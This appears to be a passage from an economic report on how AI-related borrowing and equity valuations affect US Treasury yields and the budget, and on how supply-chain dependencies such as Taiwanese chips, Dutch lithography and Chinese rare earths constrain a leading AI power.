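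In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) argues that the buildout explains little of the recent rise in yields. He divides the American economy into households, financial firms, other companies and the government, and checks which spend more than they earn. During the internet boom of the early 2000s, non-financial companies became net borrowers and for a few years accounted for the whole current account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026 they were still net savers. The government was the large borrower, so Brooks blames the budget deficit for the rise in yields. He adds that the AI explanation is popular in Washington because it distracts from the budget deficit.

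But his data stop before most of the year's AI borrowing. Companies can also push up yields while remaining net savers. If they used to save $500 billion more than they invested and now save only $200 billion more, there is $300 billion less for the government to borrow, just as if companies had borrowed it. And a large deficit does not by itself explain why yields rose in 2026. The deficit is about three and a half times as large as AI debt sales, but it grew by $217 billion in the last fiscal year, while Morgan Stanley's forecast implies that AI debt sales would grow by at least $285 billion.

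The best case that AI borrowing matters comes from De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Their February 2026 paper, *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, estimates how much interest-rate risk this borrowing adds to the market. When yields rise from 5% to 6%, a ten-year bond loses roughly 7% of its value and a 30-year bond roughly 14%, so selling one 30-year bond adds about as much risk as selling two ten-year bonds. AI companies prefer long bonds because their buildings last for decades. Using a forecast of $300 billion in AI bonds for 2026, De Vere and colleagues calculated that these could add as much risk as $360 billion of ten-year bonds, or about an eighth of what the Treasury's own sales would add.

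De Vere and colleagues also found signs of hidden borrowing. Private lenders usually charge a variable interest rate, which data-centre owners can turn into a fixed one by signing contracts called swaps. This passes the interest-rate risk on to the rest of the market, even though nobody has sold a bond. Prices of long-term Treasuries and swaps had begun to move roughly as they would if this were happening, though one of their three measures did not fit.

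They do not estimate how much this raised yields, but a rough calculation is possible. Economists at the Congressional Budget Office found in 2019 that each extra percentage point of government debt relative to GDP raises long-term interest rates by 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points. AI debt of $570 billion is about 1.8% of American GDP. If it had the same effect as government debt, it would raise yields by about 0.04 or 0.05 points, far less than the rise of about one point in the ten-year Treasury yield between January and early October 2026.

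The effect could grow. Nine of the largest technology companies plan $4.1 trillion of capital spending from 2026 to 2030, according to OECD figures republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group. If they borrowed half of that from bond markets, the same calculation gives a rise in yields of 0.1 to 0.2 points. AI bonds may raise yields more than this because their maturities are so long, or less because many of their buyers would not otherwise have bought Treasuries.

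The IMF's position is between the two. Vamvakidis and Wu attribute higher government bond yields to energy prices, worries about public finances and, in some countries, stronger growth. But the IMF warned in October that AI companies were competing with governments for investors. Randall (2026) reports in *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks* that large technology companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, had risen from less than 1% to 10% since 2024. According to 凤凰网's *IMF发出最严重警告* (2026), Marc Seidner of PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, said that AI borrowing was big enough to compete with governments but was not yet the main reason for higher yields.

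The competition may also ease. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that investors now demand a larger yield premium on many AI companies' bonds than in the autumn of 2025. This makes the bonds less close substitutes for Treasuries and further borrowing more expensive. Banks may also be nearing the limit of what they can lend to any one of these companies.

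AI can also affect yields through inflation, which Brooks's division of the economy into savers and borrowers would not show. The New York Fed (2026) found that demand from AI companies had been pushing up prices for two years, and that the increases were reaching consumer electronics. Oil raised inflation much more than AI did in 2026, so the war and the deficit probably explain most of the rise in yields, and AI a modest part.

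When yields rise, AI companies are unlikely to be the first to stop borrowing, because they expect high returns. Thierry Wizman, a strategist at the investment bank Macquarie, told ABC News that consumers would cut back instead, starting with people who can no longer afford a mortgage. AI borrowing could therefore cause political trouble for a government even if it adds little to the government's own interest bill.

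### Why foreign investors stay

A foreigner who wants shares in an American AI company usually has to buy dollars first, which supports the exchange rate. Brooks (2026), in *How the US Funds Itself*, says AI has made the United States stand out among growing economies, so there is little shortage of foreign demand for its assets. He attributes fairly weak foreign purchases of Treasuries to the strong dollar. When other currencies fall, their central banks sell Treasuries to support them, as Japan did in the summer of 2026. Brooks sees no danger that the dollar will lose its reserve role over any reasonable time horizon.

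The AI boom also makes it expensive for investors to leave American markets. Suppose a European pension fund moved $1 billion from American shares to European ones in protest at American policy. If American shares returned 10% over the next year and European shares 6%, the fund's members would be $40 million worse off. During the dispute over Greenland, European governments had no easy way to make private investors sell. High returns on AI shares give those investors another reason to refuse.

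This protection covers the government only indirectly. A fund can keep its AI shares and sell its Treasuries. When a foreigner buys AI shares from an American, the dollars go to the seller, who may or may not lend them to the government. The boom therefore does more to support the dollar than to hold down the government's borrowing costs, and in 2026 the dollar and Treasury yields rose together.

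Dependence on AI shares also gives the American government more to lose if share prices fall. American shares were worth 226% of annual output at the start of 2026, compared with 132% in 2001, according to the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026). A 20% fall would now wipe out wealth equal to 45% of annual output, compared with 26% in 2001. AI companies account for much of the rise in share prices, so AI has probably strengthened the pressure that falling shares put on President Trump over Greenland and Iran.

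A government that wants to lead in AI also has a new reason to avoid policies that make borrowing expensive. In April 2026 the IMF warned that a long war in the Middle East could significantly slow AI investment, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving up financial stability risks*. The warning may have worried Trump, but it did not stop him from declaring the ceasefire over in July.

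### Does AI help the federal budget yet?

Tax revenue from AI has had little visible effect on the federal budget. The Treasury does not report separately what it collects from AI companies, their employees and their shareholders. Rising share prices and high salaries in the industry must have added something to income tax receipts, but the deficit still grew to almost $2 trillion.

The AI build-out reduces corporate tax receipts while it lasts. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. At the 21% corporate rate, a company that buys $100 billion of servers saves $21 billion of tax in the first year, instead of the $4.2 billion a year it would save by spreading the deduction over five years. The total is the same, but the government collects the money later and has to borrow in the meantime. Corporate tax receipts fell by about 15% in the 2025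 fiscal year, partly because of this law.

The government has also tried to take a direct share of the profits. In December 2025 Trump said it would receive 25% of the revenue from sales of one of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. On sales of $20 billion a year, that would bring in $5 billion, or a quarter of one percent of the deficit.

In August 2025 the government agreed to take 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each. *The AI Collapse Is Here* (Waters, 2026) reports that Intel's shares fell 28.6% to $65.76 on 30 October 2026. If the government still owned all of its shares, it lost about $11 billion that day. Its stake would still have been worth about $28 billion, three times what it had paid, but that would cover the federal deficit for only five days.

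Official forecasts do not show AI changing this soon. The IMF predicts the American economy will grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, assuming the boom in demand for AI moderates (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). In a more optimistic scenario, companies build more and productivity rises sooner, leaving world output 0.6% above the main forecast in 2029, with the United States and Asia gaining most (中国证券报, *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性*, 2026).

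If the American economy were 1% larger, a debt of 100% of GDP would fall to 99%. The government collects about 17% of GDP in tax, so it would gain around $54 billion a year, less than 3% of the deficit. By the IMF's broader measure, American government debt is projected to rise from about 125% of GDP in 2026 to 142% in 2031, and stopping that rise would take spending cuts or tax increases worth about 4% of GDP. The extra tax revenue would provide less than 0.2% of GDP.

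The more hopeful projection by Kung and Paron runs to 2055 and assumes much more growth from AI than the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects. The CBO's forecast may prove too cautious, given how quickly AI has advanced, but the government has to sell its bonds in the meantime.

### The fall in AI shares in October 2026

The ten-year Treasury yield peaked at about 5.36% on 7 October 2026, and AI shares began to fall steeply the following week. On 15 October, bonds were headed for their biggest one-day rally in at least a year, according to MarketWatch's *Traders pile into bonds and defensive stocks* (2026). Yardeni (2026) noted in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* that the ten-year yield dropped to 5.10% that day, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected.

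The selling worsened at the end of the month. Alphabet lost about $500 billion in value on 29 October, and Intel's collapse came the next day. AsiaOne's *Stocks fall on AI cash burn worries while bonds rally with oil* (2026) reports that investors moved into American bonds because they feared AI spending would not earn enough. By then, Waters notes, the ten-year yield was down to about 4.93%. Gold, another traditional refuge, fell by 3.3% on the 30th.

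Unlike in April 2025, investors doubted the companies but not the government, so the fall in AI shares made it cheaper for the government to borrow.

October is an imperfect test, though. On the 22nd, when the Nasdaq share index fell 2.6%, the bond manager Robert Tipp cited the fighting in the Middle East and France's financial troubles alongside AI as reasons for the rush to safety, according to MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026). Yields also soon rose again, even though technology shares were still falling. In the week to 12 November, traders raised the odds they gave to two Federal Reserve rate rises by the end of January from 11% to almost 70%, MarketWatch reported.

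In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) used another fall in AI shares, in the first week of November, to test his argument about the deficit. He reasoned that if AI borrowing had been raising long-term yields, they should have dropped once investors began to expect less building. He looked at the yield that current prices imply for a ten-year bond bought ten years from now. (If ten-year bonds yield 5% and 20-year bonds 5.5%, the implied yield for the second decade is about 6%.) This implied yield did not fall along with shorter-term yields, so Brooks concluded that it reflects worry about government debt.

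This supports his view, but the evidence covers only one week, and an unexpectedly strong jobs report that week also put upward pressure on yields. When a company's share price falls, it is still bound by the leases it has signed, and it may borrow more if it can no longer sell shares at a good price.

### What would a larger fall do?

A larger fall in AI shares would reduce tax revenue, because people pay tax on the profits they make from selling shares. After the internet boom ended, federal tax on capital gains dropped from about $127 billion in 2000 to about $49 billion in 2002, a loss of roughly 0.8% of GDP. Losing the same share of GDP today would add about $250 billion a year to the deficit. The loss could be larger, since shares are now worth much more relative to the economy.

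Revenue would fall further if the economy slowed. The IMF estimated in 2025 that even a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would reduce world growth by 0.4 percentage points. The government might also have to rescue lenders. In an IMF stress test, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier.

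Lower yields could offset some of these losses if investors again treated Treasuries as a haven, which would depend on inflation. After the war with Iran began, shares and long-term government bonds fell together in the United States, Japan, Britain and the euro area, which the IMF took as a sign that such bonds were becoming less of a haven. In *US and world economy at risk from AI bust*, GlobalCapital also doubts that investors could count on Treasuries if the AI boom collapsed.

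Forced selling is another danger. Hedge funds owned about 9% of Treasuries in 2025, up from 4% in 2022, mostly for the basis trade. If losses on AI shares made their lenders nervous, the funds might have to sell Treasuries just when the government needed to borrow more. High inflation would make it harder for the Federal Reserve to step in.

A collapse of AI shares could remove the main reason Brooks gives for strong foreign demand, but the dollar might take years to fall. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than half its value by early 2002, yet the dollar kept rising for most of that time. It then fell for several years. Foreigners who sell AI shares may at first put the money into Treasuries, and take it out of the country only when they find better investments elsewhere.

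The end of the internet boom did not prevent the United States from using its power abroad. The average ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 6% in 2000 to 4% in 2003, and over the same period the government cut taxes twice and invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. But the government had entered that downturn with a budget surplus and a debt of about a third of GDP. If AI shares collapsed now, it would start with a deficit of 6% of GDP and a debt of about 100% of GDP.

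## What would a self-sufficient AI power still need from others?

The United States leads the world in AI, but it still depends on Taiwan for most of its advanced chips, on the Netherlands for the machines that print them, and on China for strong magnets. In 2025 China restricted sales of those magnets, and the American government dropped or delayed several policies to restore the supply. A state with superior AI would therefore still be exposed to foreign pressure as long as it needed parts it could not make. That might change if AI and robots could make the parts at home.

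### What the United States buys abroad

Factories in Taiwan make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that run AI models, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Nearly all of these factories belong to one company, TSMC. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of American demand for such chips by the end of its term in January 2029, a target that Taiwan's government has called "impossible".

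TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that the company's first factory there has made chips in volume since late 2024 and already adds to its profits. TSMC finished the building for its second factory in 2025 but does not expect to make 3-nanometre chips there in volume until the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC began making such chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will be almost five years behind. AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins several chips and their memory into one unit, and TSMC started work on its first American packaging plant only in 2026.

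Two of TSMC's competitors, Intel of the United States and Samsung of South Korea, released chips from the new 2-nanometre generation in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But releasing one chip early is much easier than making millions of AI processors. The research firm TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28% of the world's capacity for advanced chips by 2030, SemiMedia reports. Matching Taiwan's workforce and supplier cluster will probably take decades, according to the Stimson Center.

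All of these factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. American efforts to replace ASML's machines are at an early stage. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, a start-up developing a brighter light source, but xLight wants its device to work with ASML's machines.

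This monopoly has given the Dutch government little influence over the United States. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, and the Netherlands relies on American protection through NATO. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling these machines to China, as American officials had urged, although China would have been a large customer.

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. A few go into the strong magnets used in electric cars, missiles and robots. In 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of the magnets, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). China's share of refining had fallen to 85% by 2025 and could fall to 70% by 2035 if new projects open on time, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration,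 export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). But the magnet plants planned outside China could use only about a third of what new mines outside China should produce, so an American mine might still have to send its output to China.

A country's need for skilled foreigners is harder to measure. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Despite this, in September 2025 the American government introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

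### The rare-earth dispute of 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. By June it had approved only about a quarter of the applications, according to *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it had run short of the magnets.

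The two governments agreed on a tariff truce in Geneva on 11 May, but China was still slow to grant the licences, and Trump accused it of breaking the agreement. His government then restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a gas used to make plastics. It also said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, about 280,000 of whom were in the United States.

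At talks in London on 9 and 10 June, China promised to supply the magnets, and the United States agreed to keep admitting the students. By 2 July the United States had also lifted its limits on exports of chip design software and ethane to China, according to Reuters' *US Lifts Block on Chip Software, Ethane for China Rare Earths* (2025).

These American concessions were smaller than they looked, because the government was mostly withdrawing measures it had introduced a few weeks earlier as bargaining chips. The change in principle was larger, since American officials had usually defended export controls as a matter of national security and refused to trade them away. TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* quotes Geoffrey Gertz, a former White House official, as saying that the government had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China would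 keep pushing.

Other events that year suggest he was right. In the months before late July, the bureau that runs export controls was told to avoid tough moves against China, according to a Financial Times report in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 AI chip to China was part of the negotiations over rare earths.

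In late September the United States extended its export bans to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced much wider controls. They covered five more rare earths, and foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to sell goods made anywhere with Chinese rare earths. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and the S&P 500 fell 2.7%.

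Trump and President Xi Jinping settled the matter in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years. In return, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspended the new ownership rule for a year, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States also dropped the threatened 100% tariff.

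In February 2026 The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reported that the American government had shelved several other measures, including limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said China's leverage "ties the president's hands."

### Where the dispute stands

China has kept the rare earth export licences it introduced in April 2025. The White House said in late 2025 that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls, but dropped that claim after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*. China's magnet exports to the United States were 512 tonnes in August, 13% less than a year earlier, MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reported. Smith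 (2026) reports in *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* that some Chinese suppliers refused American orders because they feared trouble with their own government.

On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October rare earth controls, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

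China's controls have changed American policy more clearly than anything foreign creditors have done since 1971. Few companies can make the magnets China withholds, whereas many investors can buy the Treasuries it sells. The shortage reached factories within weeks, and China gave up only a few billion dollars a year in magnet sales. Trump had other reasons to settle at Busan, since he wanted to sell soybeans and shares had fallen on 10 October.

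China's leverage also had limits. The most important American controls on AI chips survived the London talks. A new rule further restricting China's access to these chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The American government was therefore willing to risk its supply of magnets to protect its lead in AI.

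China's pressure helped some outsiders and harmed others. Chinese students could keep studying in the United States, although the dispute had put their visas at risk. Suzuki had to stop making one of its cars in Japan, and several European suppliers shut production lines. An analyst quoted by AsiaOne thought China had also shifted the American position on Taiwan in its favour. If so, the Taiwanese may be less safe because China found a way to restrain the United States.

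### Why a gain from trade need not bring influence

Economists have a standard reason to expect that even a country with far better AI would go on trading. By the principle of comparative advantage, a country gains by concentrating on what it does best relative to its other options, even if it is better than its partner at everything. Suppose one day's work produces the following:

| Country | Robots | or magnets | What one robot costs in magnets |
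|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Partner | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The leader is better than its partner at making both robots and magnets. The workers it would need to make 24 magnets could instead make 12 robots. If the two countries trade one robot for three magnets, the leader can buy the 24 magnets for 8 robots and is 4 robots better off. The partner gains too, because it receives 8 robots for magnets made by workers who could have made only 4.8 robots.

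Now suppose the leader has 100 workers and the partner has 10. With trade, the leader gets its magnets and 992 robots a day. Without trade, it gets the same magnets and 988 robots, a loss of 0.4%. The partner would drop from 13.2 robots a day to 10, a loss of almost a quarter, so only the leader can credibly threaten to stop trading.

This result depends on the leader being able to move workers into magnet-making at once. If it has no magnet factory and its robots need magnets, stopping the trade could cost it all 992 robots. A supplier's influence therefore depends on how long the buyer would take to replace the supply, and on how much it has in storage:

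loss = monthly loss × (months to replace the supply − months of stock)

If a magnet shortage costs a country $10 billion a month, replacement capacity takes 36 months to build and stocks last 12 months, the country loses $240 billion. If AI shortened construction to 12 months, the country would lose nothing, even though it would still be buying magnets abroad when the dispute began.

An input's price is a poor guide to this loss. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, according to the IEA, but a factory can't finish the car without them. The IEA estimates that if China enforced all of its controls, the United States could lose more than $1.5 trillion of production a year. By comparison, a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports for every country outside China would cost about $200 million to run.

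A supplier that uses this leverage tends to lose it, because the remedies are so cheap compared with the damage. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan cut its demand for them by 30%. In July 2025 the American Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The IEA estimates that supplying all countries outside China would cost about $60 billion over ten years, less than a tenth of what four American technology companies expected to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026 alone. Equipment and experience are harder to get than money. Very few firms outside China make the necessary machines, and orders can take years.

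### While the leader is still building

A state trying to become self-sufficient would at first need more from others, including outside capital for its data centres and rare-earth magnets for its robots. The IEA expects robotics and automation to make up a growing share of rare-earth demand after 2030. If AI made most other things cheap, the few inputs AI could not provide would limit how fast the economy grew, and whoever sold them could charge more. Foreign suppliers might gain influence for some years before losing it.

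AI would probably replace some imports much sooner than others. Foreign researchers' work may be among the first, because most of it happens on computers. AI could also help fill gaps in technical knowledge, such as how best to separate particular rare earths or make magnets to a customer's specification. Replacing foreign factories takes longer, because even after a building is finished, engineers must install the machines and get them to make usable products consistently. TSMC's second Arizona plant was expected to start volume production about two years after its building was completed.

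Which minerals a state can mine depends on its geology. The United States has rare earths in the ground but imports all of its manganese and natural graphite. Recycling and substitutes could reduce the need for imports, and a rich state could store several years' supply. It could also buy from many countries, so that none of them could do much harm alone by cutting off supply.

If robots later built the refineries, the chip factories and more robots, foreigners would have little left to withhold. They could refuse to sell minerals or buy the leader's goods, but the leader might lose no more than the 0.4% in the example. AI could then plausibly remove the checks that foreign suppliers and lenders impose. Those checks still hold today, and the schedules for chips and magnets suggest that they will last into the 2030s unless AI greatly speeds up construction.

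### Pressure from companies and investors at home

A state that needed nothing from abroad would still have investors and companies of its own. Domestic bondholders could pressure it as long as it had to borrow. If it came to fund itself with taxes from AI companies, the owners of those companies would have more influence over it than bondholders.

Companies already influence American policy on AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued for months that the curbs on chip sales to China had failed, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let the company sell one of its advanced chips there. Carmakers' shortages of magnets also helped to make magnets a priority for the government. In both cases, companies wanted to protect their own sales or production, so outsiders would benefit only if their interests matched those of the companies.

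A company that supplies AI to the government can also refuse to allow certain uses. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government could do without Anthropic's models because other companies sold similar ones. If a single company had the only leading model, its refusal would be much harder to get around, but the government would have a stronger reason to take the company over.

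### Could other countries keep the leader dependent?

Foreigners could preserve some outside influence by owning large stakes in AI companies. Gulf states already own small ones. If foreign governments and pension funds owned 30% of the leading companies, they would receive 30% of any dividends, which could matter a great deal to countries whose workers had lost income to AI. But shareholders cannot stop a government from going to war or imposing tariffs. The dominant state could also threaten to freeze the shares, which might make their foreign owners more cautious about opposing it.

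Shareholders can collect dividends and vote only because the leading state's own courts enforce those rights. States have seized foreign companies before. During the First World War, the American government confiscated the American business of Bayer, the German drug company, and in December 1918 auctioned it to an American firm.

Several countries could instead develop advanced AI together. Researchers at Forethought have suggested modelling such a project on Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61% of the investment but needed other members' support for important decisions. It had a practical reason to accept this, since an international telephone call needs a ground station at both ends. But an AI model is a computer file, so a member with enough chips of its own could copy it, leave the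 project and run the model alone.

A third possibility is to leave the supply chain divided on purpose, with chip factories in Taiwan, lithography in the Netherlands and magnets in several other countries. No state could then build advanced AI without the others' consent. American policy is moving in the opposite direction because a divided chain is fragile. An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan could stop production for everyone. Many Taiwanese see their chip industry as a "silicon shield" that gives other countries a reason to defend the island, but the Stimson Center says that American pressure to move factories has made them doubt that protection.

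In 2025, a supply chain split between countries protected a foreign owner more than its legal title did. At the end of September, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands with a Chinese parent company. But Nexperia finished most of its chips at a plant in China, and the Chinese government blocked their export, leaving carmakers in several countries short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, although a Dutch court kept the firm's Chinese chief executive suspended.

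The protection is weaker when the leader can find another supplier. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the American F-35 fighter when the United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. Replacing these suppliers cost roughly $500 million to $600 million, a small sum for the American government, and the United States kept buying some Turkish parts for about three more years. With advanced AI and robots, a leader might replace such suppliers for even less.

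A leading AI power could also renounce any agreement that kept it dependent, as Nixon renounced the promise to exchange dollars for gold once it became too expensive to keep. Factories in other countries are more secure than shares or treaties, because the leading power would have to take them by force and might destroy them in the attempt. Even a captured chip factory would soon need spare parts and engineers from ASML. But this dependence protects other countries only until the leading power can make its own machines, so countries that want lasting concessions have reason to bargain early. Taiwan, for example, will have less to offer once the factories in Arizona can make the newest chips.
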